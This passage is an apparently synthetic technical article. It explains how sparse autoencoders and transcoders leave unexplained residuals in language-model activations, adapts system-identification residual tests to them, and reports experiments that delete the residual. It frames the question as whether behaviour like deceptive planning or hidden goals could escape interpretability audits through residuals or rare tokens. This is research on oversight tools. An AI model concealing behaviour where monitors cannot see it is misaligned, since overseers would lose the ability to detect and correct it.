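# What feature decompositions of neural networks leave unexplained, and whether dangerous behaviour could hide there

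## What a feature decomposition is and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. There are thousands of these numbers, and a person can't interpret them directly. One of the field's main tools is therefore the feature decomposition, which describes the network's internal activity as a short list of items that a person can label, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". In practice, the items never add up to exactly the original activity, and the network also computes with the part they leave out.

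### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

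*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each transformer layer reads its input from a running sum and adds its result back to it. This sum, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Two kinds of component write to it. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each token separately.

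The *residual stream* is the network's main channel, through which all the layers communicate. The *residual* is the part of an activation that the features in a decomposition do not account for. A decomposition of the residual stream therefore has a residual, which is usually a small part of the stream. The two terms are otherwise unrelated, and "residual" alone always means the part left over from a decomposition.

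An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much evidence suggests that networks store many concepts as directions in that space, which would explain why a list of features can describe an activation. The further an activation reaches along the "French" direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. If every concept's direction were perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 concepts, but networks seem to hold far more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

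A single number can store two concepts if they rarely occur together. Suppose concept A pushes the number up and concept B pushes it down. A value of 3 then means A at strength 3, and a value of −2 means B at strength 2. If both occur at once, at those strengths, the number is 1 and looks like a weak A. Shi and colleagues show more generally that as two concepts stored this way become rarer, a rule with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear rule leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. So a method for recovering concepts from activations needs some kind of cut-off, and it needs most concepts to be absent most of the time.

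### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, with both of those requirements built in. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

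Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder compares $x$ with each entry in a learned dictionary, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of the results to zero. The output, $f(x)$, is a list of strengths, one per dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) and adds up the results, plus a constant. A feature is one such direction together with its strength on the token. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features.

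Training minimises two things at once, the reconstruction error and a penalty $S$ on using many features:

$$\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths (the "L1" penalty), largely because the number of active features is awkward to optimise directly. Two later designs control that number more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any strength below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

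The residual is then a plain subtraction:

$$e(x) = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$$

Suppose an activation has three entries, (5, 2, 1), and an SAE has one feature for the first entry, one for the second and none for the third. The SAE might return (4.8, 1.9, 0), leaving a residual of (0.2, 0.1, 1). Adding the residual back restores the activation exactly, but the explanation is still incomplete because nobody has a label for the residual.

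Transcoders apply the same idea to a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder that takes the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to produce the sublayer's output as a sparse sum of feature directions. The residual is the sublayer's true output minus the transcoder's output. Some versions, including those in Gemma Scope 2, add a direct linear path from input to output so that the features don't have to represent the linear part of the sublayer's computation. Researchers use transcoders to draw circuit diagrams of how one feature affects another, in which the residual appears as unlabelled "error nodes".

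### Measuring sparsity and fit

Three numbers appear in almost every SAE paper, and each is easy to misread.

**L0** is the average number of active features per token. If an SAE uses 40 features on one token, 60 on the next and 80 on a third, its L0 over those tokens is 60. Lowering L0 shortens the list of active features but usually makes the residual larger. A dictionary can leave no residual and still explain nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having an entry for every possible activation.

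**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** divides the size of the residual by the spread of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 200 from their mean and the residual has an average squared length of 30, the FVU is 0.15, and the SAE explains 85 per cent of the variance.

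FVU pools the variance from all directions, so an SAE can have a low FVU while missing much of the variance outside one dominant direction. Suppose the total variance is 1,000, and 990 of it lies along a single direction that the SAE reconstructs perfectly. If the SAE misses 3 of the other 10, the FVU is only 0.3 per cent, but the SAE has missed 30 per cent of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models, several of which have a few enormous values that put most of the variance on one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Qwen is the extreme case. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the FVU outside the dominant direction is only about twice the overall FVU.

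**Loss recovered** asks about the network's predictions instead. The loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token, and lower is better. An experimenter runs the network normally, then with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and then with the activation deleted (set to zero). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the score as

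$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with deletion} - \text{normal loss}}$$

Suppose a network has a normal loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the reconstruction inserted and to 13 with the activation deleted. The score is $1 - 1/11$, or about 91 per cent, even though the reconstruction has raised the loss by half and cut the typical probability given to the correct token from about 14 per cent to about 5 per cent. The score is high because it compares the reconstruction with deletion, which makes the network perform worse than random guessing. Picking at random among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.5.

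Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported that it scored 98.2 per cent against a baseline that sets the activation to zero, but that inserting its reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The score also depends on the baseline, and some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero. If that gave a loss of 8 in the example above, the same SAE would score 83 per cent, even though it raised the loss by the same amount. Shi and colleagues warn that scores on the two baselines are not comparable. McDougall and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the rise in loss itself.

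FVU also doesn't always indicate how much a decomposition affects the network's predictions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with 80 and 160 active features on a Qwen3 model. The extra features made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the network's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLP sublayers of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the output with a learned linear map. This gave predictions closer to the original model's than a transcoder did, despite a substantially higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

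*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fit as "necessary but not sufficient". Loss recovered has a further weakness for safety because it is an average. If a behaviour occurs on one token in 100,000, the reconstruction could add 10 to the loss on each of those tokens and raise the average by only 0.0001.

### What a residual can contain

The made-up residual above, (0.2, 0.1, 1), mixes two kinds of content. The 1 comes from something the dictionary has no entry for. The 0.2 and 0.1 are the amounts by which the SAE underestimated two features it did find. Real residuals can also contain a third kind, structure that no short list of directions would fit, however long the SAE was trained.

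**Features not yet learned.** Larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, so a small dictionary's residual must hold some of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Shi and colleagues review a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that used artificial data with 3,200 known true directions and gave the SAE the same number of features. Some concepts were common and most were rare, as one would expect in real text. Two standard SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The data was artificial, and other designs in the study recovered up to 43 per cent, but the result shows that an SAE can have a respectable FVU and still miss most of the true directions. This is slightly worrying because a behaviour that a developer fears is probably rare in the text used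 to train the SAE.

**Dense or curved structure.** An SAE assumes that a few straight directions are enough to represent each token. Engels (2025) reports in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A circle takes two coordinates, and an SAE can only approximate it with several separate directions, using more of them for a closer fit. Other structure may be dense, using a great many directions for every token. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but that the curve that best fits their results levels off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain something like unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can barely compress. That floor is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes anyone has trained, and another decomposition method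 might not have it.

**The SAE introduces errors of its own.** The clearest example is shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 and the L1 penalty has weight 1. The SAE then chooses the strength $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is $f = 1/2$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this happens even when the SAE could reconstruct the activation perfectly. Newer designs suffer less from shrinkage, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) still found reconstructions about 10 per cent too short in the first Gemma Scope release. Features can also stop activating altogether during training, after which they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90 per cent of features when no countermeasures were used.

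A bigger dictionary should help with missing features, and better training should help with shrinkage, but neither would do much about dense structure. However, the residual is a single vector, so looking at it doesn't reveal which part came from which source. Engels and colleagues began to separate the sources by measuring how much of the residual a linear map can predict from the activation.

Even if we knew what a residual contains, we still wouldn't know whether the network uses it. Its size is a poor guide, since a small residual could matter a good deal and a large one could be harmless. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split each of the vectors a model uses to represent particular concepts into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words, held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.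 Swapping that part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder. That remainder is not an SAE's residual, and nobody seems to have replicated the result. Shi and colleagues also report that Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that devoted 593 features to a high-variance direction that had no effect on the network's output after the first token.

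McDougall and colleagues hope that SAEs will help to audit whether models are "planning deceptively, or pursuing hidden goals", and they list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice. An auditor who reads the features works from $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$, while the network's later layers receive $x$, so the auditor misses whatever those layers take from the residual $e(x)$. The auditor would want to know which of these contents a given residual has, whether the network uses them, and whether behaviour that matters for safety could depend on them. Engineers who fit models to measured machines have long faced the first of these questions, and they have standard tests for whether a residual contains a pattern that the model should have captured.

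## How engineers test what a fitted model fails to explain

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of dynamic systems, such as machines and chemical plants, from measurements (Ljung, *Perspectives on System Identification*). A dynamic system is one whose output depends on past inputs as well as the present one. A heated room is an example, because it stays warm for a while after the heater goes off. An engineer could record the heater's power and the room's temperature every minute, then fit a formula that predicts the temperature from the power.

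The power is the input, $u(t)$, and the temperature is the output, $y(t)$. The residual is the measured output minus the model's prediction:

$$\varepsilon(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

Some of the residual will be noise, such as draughts and thermometer errors. The rest is what the model should have captured but didn't. NI's *Validating Models* (2023), a manual for engineering software, describes the residual of an adequate model as white noise that is independent of the input. White noise is a series of uncorrelated values, so earlier values don't help predict later ones.

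A small made-up system shows what each test can detect. Suppose the truth is

$$y(t) = u(t) + 0.5\,u(t-1) + e(t)$$

where $u$ is white with variance 1 and $e$ is white noise with variance 0.25. An engineer who forgets that the previous input matters fits the model $\hat{y}(t) = u(t)$. The residual is then $0.5\,u(t-1) + e(t)$. Its variance is 0.5, of which half is noise and half is missed structure, but the engineer has only the sum to look at.

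### The whiteness test

The whiteness test checks whether the residual at one time predicts the residual at another. For a residual with mean zero and $N$ measurements, the autocorrelation at a delay, or lag, of $k$ steps is

$$r_\varepsilon(k) = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{N} \varepsilon(t)\,\varepsilon(t-k)}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} \varepsilon(t)^2}$$

Even pure noise gives values slightly off zero by chance. If the residual is white, about 95 per cent of the values fall within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{N}$, which is $\pm 0.062$ for 1,000 measurements.

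Checking lags one at a time has two drawbacks. Among twenty lags, about one will fall outside the band by luck, and a lot of small correlations can all stay inside it. The Ljung–Box statistic, which Greta Ljung (no relation to the Ljung quoted above) and George Box published in 1978, pools the first $m$ lags:

$$Q = N(N+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{r_\varepsilon(k)^2}{N-k}$$

For white noise, $Q$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, or fewer if the engineer has also fitted a model of the noise. With twenty lags, it exceeds 31.4 only 5 per cent of the time. If all twenty autocorrelations were 0.05, each would pass on its own, but $Q$ would be about 51 and the residual would clearly fail. In *System Identification, Lecture 6*, Pelckmans (2015) gives a simpler version that multiplies the sum of squared autocorrelations by $N$, which makes little difference in long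 records. He also gives a cruder check, counting how often the residual changes sign. White noise changes sign on about half of all steps, so 1,000 measurements should give roughly 470 to 530 changes.

The residual in the example passes all of these tests, even though half of it is structure the model missed. One value contains $u(t-1)$ and the next contains $u(t)$, which are unrelated draws, so the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag and the whiteness test can't detect the missed structure.

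A failed test can also have more than one cause. NI suggests that the model may have the wrong structure or too low an order, meaning too little freedom. But the noise might also have a pattern, as when a draught lasts for several minutes. Schoukens and Ljung note in *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) that adding a linear model of the noise can then improve predictions without changing the part of the model that links input to output.

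### The independence test

The missing term in the example comes from the input, so the engineer has to compare the residual with the input. The cross-correlation at lag $k$, for an input that also has mean zero, is

$$r_{\varepsilon u}(k) = \frac{\sum_t \varepsilon(t)\,u(t-k)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \varepsilon(t)^2 \,\sum_t u(t)^2}}$$

At lag 1 the example gives $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 1}$, or 0.71, which is more than eleven times the band of 0.062. Every other lag gives about zero. MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis?* explains that a peak at lag $k$ means the model misdescribes the part of the output that comes from $u(t-k)$. A peak at a negative lag, where the residual correlates with later inputs, often has a different cause. It can mean feedback, as when a thermostat turns up the heater after a draught.

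The band of $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ is right only if the residual or the input is white. Douma, Bombois and Van den Hof (2005), in *Validity of the Standard Cross-Correlation Test for Model Structure Validation*, set out the more general band. Scaled to match the correlation above, it is

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{1 + 2\sum_{k\geq 1} r_u(k)\,r_\varepsilon(k)}$$

where $r_u$ is the input's autocorrelation. If the input's autocorrelation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each step and the residual's by 0.5, the band for 1,000 measurements widens from 0.062 to 0.10.

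Douma and colleagues also found a circularity in the standard test. The band should reflect how much correlation the noise alone could produce, but the test estimates the noise from the residual, which includes any structure the model has missed. The missed structure therefore widens the band it must exceed to be detected. In their simulation, a second-order model fitted to 256 measurements of a fourth-order system passed the test even though it was badly wrong around one of the system's resonances. In the example above, the same effect makes the band 1.41 times too wide, which is far too little to hide a correlation of 0.71. One of their remedies is to apply the same input twice and subtract one output from the other, which cancels everything the input caused and leaves only noise.

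### Missed terms that are not linear

Now suppose the model misses $0.5(u(t-1)^2 - 1)$ instead, and that $u$ is Gaussian. This term is the same for an input of 2 as for an input of −2, so positive and negative inputs cancel in the cross-correlation, which is zero. The residual passes both tests, even though its correlation with $u(t-1)^2$ is 0.82.

Billings and Voon (1985), in *Correlation Based Model Validity Tests for Nonlinear Models*, derived tests for omissions of this kind. Billings, Jamaluddin and Chen (1992), in *Properties of neural networks with applications to modelling non-linear dynamical systems*, list five conditions that the residual of an adequate model should meet:

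$$\begin{aligned}
&E[\varepsilon(t-k)\,\varepsilon(t)] = 0 \quad (k \neq 0)\\
&E[u(t-k)\,\varepsilon(t)] = 0\\
&E[(u^2(t-k) - \overline{u^2})\,\varepsilon(t)] = 0\\
&E[(u^2(t-k) - \overline{u^2})\,\varepsilon^2(t)] = 0\\
&E[\varepsilon(t)\,\varepsilon(t-1-k)\,u(t-1-k)] = 0 \quad (k \geq 0)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $E$ is the average over time and $\overline{u^2}$ is the average of $u^2$. The first two lines are the whiteness and independence tests. The third correlates the residual with the squared input. The fourth tests whether the residual tends to be larger in magnitude when the input is large. The fifth tests for terms that multiply past noise by past input.

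The table gives the correlations for four things a model could miss, assuming $u$ and $e$ are Gaussian. The noise in the last row is $e(t) + 0.8\,e(t-1)$, but the engineer treated it as white.

| What the model misses | Residual with its previous value | Residual with $u(t-1)$ | Residual with $u(t-1)^2$ | Squared residual with $u(t-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,u(t-1)$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |
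| $0.5(u(t-1)^2 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| $0.5\,u(t-1)\,u(t-2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| $0.8\,e(t-1)$ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each test detects only its own kind of structure. The product of two inputs is the hardest case in the table to detect, since only the squared residual reveals it. But the squared residual correlates with $u(t-1)^2$ in all of the top three rows, so the engineer would have to try several candidate terms to find the missing one.

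Billings and colleagues applied the tests to small neural networks. Their networks were models of other systems, whereas in interpretability the network is the system being modelled. In one simulation the true output depended on $u(t-1)$, $u(t-2)$ and $y(t-1)$, but they gave the network only $u(t-1)$ and $y(t-1)$. The correlations went well outside the bands and indicated a missing input at lag 2. After they added $u(t-2)$ and retrained the network, only the whiteness test still failed, because the simulated noise was correlated over time. The derivation of the tests covers smooth nonlinear systems, but neural networks can also represent other systems, so they say that nobody can guarantee the tests will catch every missing term.

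Billings and Tao (1990), in *Model Validity Tests for Nonlinear Signal Processing Applications*, studied the case where there is no separate input to measure. They reported that the ordinary autocorrelation of the residual detects only some of the possible missing terms, while the autocorrelation of the squared residual detects all of them. Schoukens and Ljung say that engineers often don't go on to check correlations among three or more quantities. A correlation among four quantities has three separate lags, so twenty values of each lag would give 8,000 numbers to inspect, and the amount of data needed to estimate them grows quickly.

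### Fresh records and simulation

A flexible model can fit the noise in the record used to build it, which makes the residual look smaller than it should. Engineers therefore validate a model on a separate record. Schoukens and Ljung give a common score for the comparison, which is 100 per cent for a perfect match:

$$\text{fit} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}\right)$$

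The fraction under the square root is the FVU, so this scale is a harsher way to report the same quantity. An SAE with an FVU of 0.15 scores only 61 per cent.

New test data can be too similar to the fitting data to reveal a model's errors. Schoukens and Ljung describe a model of a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches. The model did well on new input of the same kind it was fitted to. It did much worse on another input with almost the same maximum size and frequency content, because that input drove the oscillator into states that the fitting data had never reached. In another of their examples, engineers fitted models of a vehicle clutch to smoothly varying random signals, and the models failed completely on the sudden spikes of current that the clutch's controller used.

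The result of the comparison also depends on whether the model is given past measured outputs. In prediction, the model uses the outputs measured so far to predict the next one, whereas in simulation it has only the inputs, so its errors can build up. Ljung (2001), in *Linear Time-Invariant Models of Non-linear Time-varying Systems*, gives an extreme example. He simulated a long, thin rotating body, applying the turning force about 6 degrees away from the axis whose rotation he measured, which made the motion highly nonlinear. He then fitted a third-order linear model to 10,000 noise-free data points, and it passed both the whiteness test and the independence test. The model explained 99.97 per cent of the output's variation when predicting one step ahead, but only 0.13 per cent in simulation.

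The high figure isn't strong evidence of a good model, because even a crude model can predict the next value from the last few if the output changes slowly between measurements. The passed tests are more troubling, and Ljung shows that they weren't a coincidence. For any input and output whose averages and correlations settle down over time, some linear system with a white residual reproduces all of the ordinary correlations, and its residual is also uncorrelated with past inputs. Tests that use only those correlations can't distinguish the real system from the linear one, however much data the engineer collects. In the rotating-body example, the linear method modelled the discrepancy as noise, although the simulation had none.

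### How much freedom to give the model

If a model fails, the obvious response is to give it more parameters. The error on the fitting data will then almost always fall, whether or not the new parameters describe anything real. Order criteria charge the model for each one. With $V$ for the mean squared residual and $d$ for the number of parameters, the usual three are the final prediction error (FPE), the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

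$$\mathrm{FPE} = V\,\frac{1 + d/N}{1 - d/N}, \qquad \mathrm{AIC} = \log V + \frac{2d}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = \log V + \frac{d \log N}{N}$$

The engineer picks the model with the lowest score. In the first example, adding a term for $u(t-1)$ halves $V$ from 0.5 to 0.25, so $\log V$ falls by 0.69. For 1,000 measurements, AIC adds a penalty of 0.002 for the extra parameter and BIC adds 0.007. Both penalties are much smaller than the fall in $\log V$, so the model with the extra term has the lower score under either criterion.

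AIC and BIC differ in how often they accept useless parameters. Even a useless parameter lowers $V$ a little by fitting the noise. With 1,000 measurements, the drop is large enough for AIC to accept the parameter about 16 per cent of the time and for BIC to accept it about 1 per cent of the time. Pelckmans notes that FPE and AIC agree in long records and tend to choose models that are too large. A BIC-type penalty converges on the right order as the data grows, provided that the right model is among the candidates.

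None of the three takes the pattern of the residual into account. They compare candidate models with each other, so if every candidate lacks the right kind of term, the best-scoring model is still wrong. An engineer who considered only linear terms for the squared-input example would keep the original model, because no linear term would reduce the error by more than expected from chance.

### Fitting a second model to the residual

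A pass or fail result doesn't measure how much the model has missed. *The role of model validation for assessing the size of the unmodeled dynamics* (Ljung and Guo, 1997) examines this problem and how engineers come to trust a model through the classical tests. A more direct approach is to treat the residual as the output of a new system and fit a second model to it, called a model error model. *Model Error Models* (2005), a page from a software manual, recommends this as a complement to the usual tests. Its example predicts the residual from ten past inputs and plots the result by frequency to show where the original model goes wrong.

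For the missed term $0.5\,u(t-1)$, a linear error model would recover the coefficient of 0.5 and explain half of the residual's variance, which is the square of the 0.71 correlation. For the squared term, a linear error model would explain none of the variance, while one that included $u(t-1)^2$ would explain two-thirds of it. Ljung points out that a linear error model only restates the independence test. He argues that nonlinear error models are more interesting, and suggests fitting a neural network or another flexible model.

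Ljung did not want the error model to repair the original one. If the error model finds a definite missing term, the engineer should add it to the original model. The purpose of the error model is to put a limit on how wrong the original could be, in the form

$$\|\varepsilon\| \leq \beta\,\|u\| + \alpha$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the overall size of a signal, $\beta$ is the largest effect the unmodelled part can have per unit of input, and $\alpha$ allows for noise. An engineer can then design a controller that copes with any error within the limit. Ljung tried a simple estimate of $\beta$, based on the largest ratio of residual to recent input anywhere in the record. On 200 simulated systems, the estimates were typically off by about a third. When he went back to the rotating body, an error model of this kind showed that no linear model could be relied on, which the whiteness and independence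 tests had failed to show.

That is a good result for a crude method, but Ljung added a disclaimer. If the residual depends on the last twenty inputs, and the range of each input is divided into ten steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible combinations. A record of 10,000 measurements covers at most one in $10^{16}$ of them. The record has no data on the rest, so the engineer has to assume that the missing function is smooth or has some other known form. This problem is much worse for activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

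### Applying the tests to activations

In interpretability, the neural network takes the place of the machine and the SAE or transcoder takes the place of the fitted model. Each engineering test then has a rough counterpart:

| Engineering test | Counterpart for activations |
|---|---|
| Whiteness | Correlate the residual on one token with the residual on earlier tokens, or the residual at one layer with the residual at another |
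| Independence | Correlate the residual with current and earlier activations, or with known properties of the text |
| Billings–Voon | Correlate the residual, or its squared length, with squares and products of features |
| Fresh records | Measure the residual on new documents, including the kinds of text the auditor is worried about |
| Order criteria | Weigh the fall in reconstruction error against dictionary size and L0 |
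| Model error model | Train a second model to predict the residual |

The linear map that Engels and colleagues used to predict the residual from the activation is a model error model in this sense.

Token position is the closest match to time, because a transformer that predicts the next token lets earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. If the network is writing the text itself, there is also feedback, since each token it produces becomes part of its later input. Layers are a worse match. The residual stream carries its contents forward from layer to layer, so if two SAEs at neighbouring layers lack the same feature, their residuals will correlate even if nothing happened in between. Separate documents usually have no meaningful order, but they serve as fresh records. Differences between documents also explain a common pattern, in which the autocorrelation within documents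 is about the same at every lag. If a tenth of the residual's variance comes from something constant within each document, such as an unlabelled feature for its language, that autocorrelation will be about 0.1.

Residuals here are also vectors, so each correlation becomes a table of correlations between coordinates. Averaging the dot products of neighbouring residuals is simpler, but it would miss cases where a residual in one direction on one token predicts a residual in a different direction on the next.

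**Noise.** The formulas assume that some of the residual is random, but a network run is deterministic, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a researcher applied Douma and colleagues' remedy by running the same text twice, the activations would be the same and the estimated noise would be zero. The whole residual is therefore a function of the input, and if it looks like noise, the tests have failed to find its pattern. Schoukens and Ljung give a simple case. If the truth is $y = u^3$ and $u$ is Gaussian with variance 1, the best linear model is $3u$. This model leaves 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the residual has zero correlation with $u$ even though $u$ determines it exactly. They say an untrained user would find it very hard to tell such an error from real noise.

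When an engineer fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, the residual is uncorrelated with every term in the model. Adding a penalty can make the residual correlated with them. Suppose the truth is $y = u + e$, with the same noise as before, and the engineer adds a penalty of 0.1 times the squared coefficient. The fitted coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.91, and the residual then has a correlation of 0.18 with the input, almost three times the band for 1,000 measurements. The model therefore fails the independence test even though it has exactly the right form. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty has the same problem.

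SAEs pose a further problem for the independence test, because the activation is both the input and the target. An activation is its reconstruction plus its residual, so even a residual uncorrelated with the reconstruction must correlate with the activation. Pooled over all dimensions, that correlation equals the square root of the FVU, which is 0.39 for an FVU of 0.15. Every imperfect SAE with such a residual would fail, so the failure adds no information beyond the FVU. The test is more meaningful for a transcoder, which has a separate input and output. But if the transcoder includes an unpenalised linear path from input to output, training pushes the linear correlation between input and residual towards zero. The transcoder then passes linear tests more or less automatically, and only nonlinear tests could reveal anything.

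With 500,000 tokens, the 5 per cent significance threshold for a correlation, $1.96/\sqrt{N}$, falls to 0.0028. A correlation of 0.003 would then be significant but explain less than a thousandth of one per cent of the variance. Nearly every correlation will pass this threshold, so its size is more useful than its significance. The size also needs to be checked on text not used for fitting, because a linear predictor with 4,000 inputs, fitted to 500,000 tokens, would appear to explain about 0.8 per cent of the variance in an unrelated residual.

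The band is probably wrong for activations, because tokens in the same document are not independent and the textbook formulas for uncertainty assume that the errors don't depend on the input. Schoukens and Ljung describe a wind-tunnel experiment on an aircraft wing in which those formulas understated the variation between repeated runs by about a factor of three. They advise repeating the experiment with different inputs and measuring the spread directly. For a language model, a researcher could do this by computing the correlation separately on many sets of documents.

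How small the error must be depends on the purpose. Schoukens and Ljung accept that engineers can tolerate a clearly detected error if it stays below a level they have chosen. An average over ordinary text can hide a rare behaviour in this test, as it can in loss recovered. An auditor worried about such a behaviour would have to look at text in which it occurs, as the clutch engineers had to test their models on spikes.

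In the heated room, the residual is an error in the temperature, which is what the engineer wants to predict. In a neural network, it is an error in an activation, which is only an intermediate step, so correlations within the residual can't show whether the network uses it. To test this, a researcher can delete the residual, run the same text again and compare the predictions. Engineers can't always experiment this freely, and NI warns that making arbitrary changes to the input of a chemical plant could cause an explosion.

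## Deleting the residual and measuring the damage

Deleting the residual means passing the reconstruction $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$ to the later layers in place of the activation $x$. Almost any change to an activation alters the model's predictions a little, so the damage is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most of the argument over these experiments has been about which baseline to use.

### Gurnee's experiment

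Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the three-number example from earlier, the activation (5, 2, 1) has a residual of (0.2, 0.1, 1), whose length is 1.02, so the random point would be 1.02 away from (5, 2, 1) in a random direction. If the SAE's error were like random noise, replacing the activation with either point should do about the same damage.

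Gurnee measured the damage mainly with the KL divergence, which compares the network's original probabilities $P$ for the next token with the probabilities $Q$ after the swap:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the network's predictions haven't changed. If a network gave two tokens 80 and 20 per cent and now gives them 60 and 40, the KL is 0.09. Gurnee preferred KL to loss recovered because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so deleting the residual could rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens without affecting the loss.

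Gurnee tested SAEs with about 24,600 features each on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. He ran 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, replacing one layer of the residual stream at a time. At every layer, the reconstruction produced a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random point did, and a rise in loss two to four times as large. For SAEs trained on the output of attention, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect there, because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have added to it.

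One possible cause was shrinkage, since SAE reconstructions tend to be too short. Gurnee tested this by keeping the original activation's direction and cutting its length to match the reconstruction's, and the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction back to full length made the damage slightly worse, so the problem was its direction. SAE errors on neighbouring tokens may also resemble each other and add up, while random errors don't. Gurnee therefore repeated the experiment, swapping only one token's activation per passage. Both kinds of error did less damage, but the SAE error still did more than twice as much as the random error on that token.

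The damage also varied between tokens. For a sample of tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, but also suggested that the random points might be an unfair comparison.

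### A fairer comparison

Activations vary more in some directions than in others. Gurnee imagined a layer with 1,000 dimensions in which most activations lie within 500 and the rest have little effect on the network's output. About half of a random change's squared length would fall in those less important dimensions. The share is probably smaller for an SAE's error, which is the difference between a real activation and a sum of directions learned from real activations. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the length, so an SAE error that stayed in the used dimensions would do about twice the damage of an equally long random change, even if nothing else about it were unusual. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 would mean that GPT-2 small used only about 170 of its 768 dimensions at that layer.

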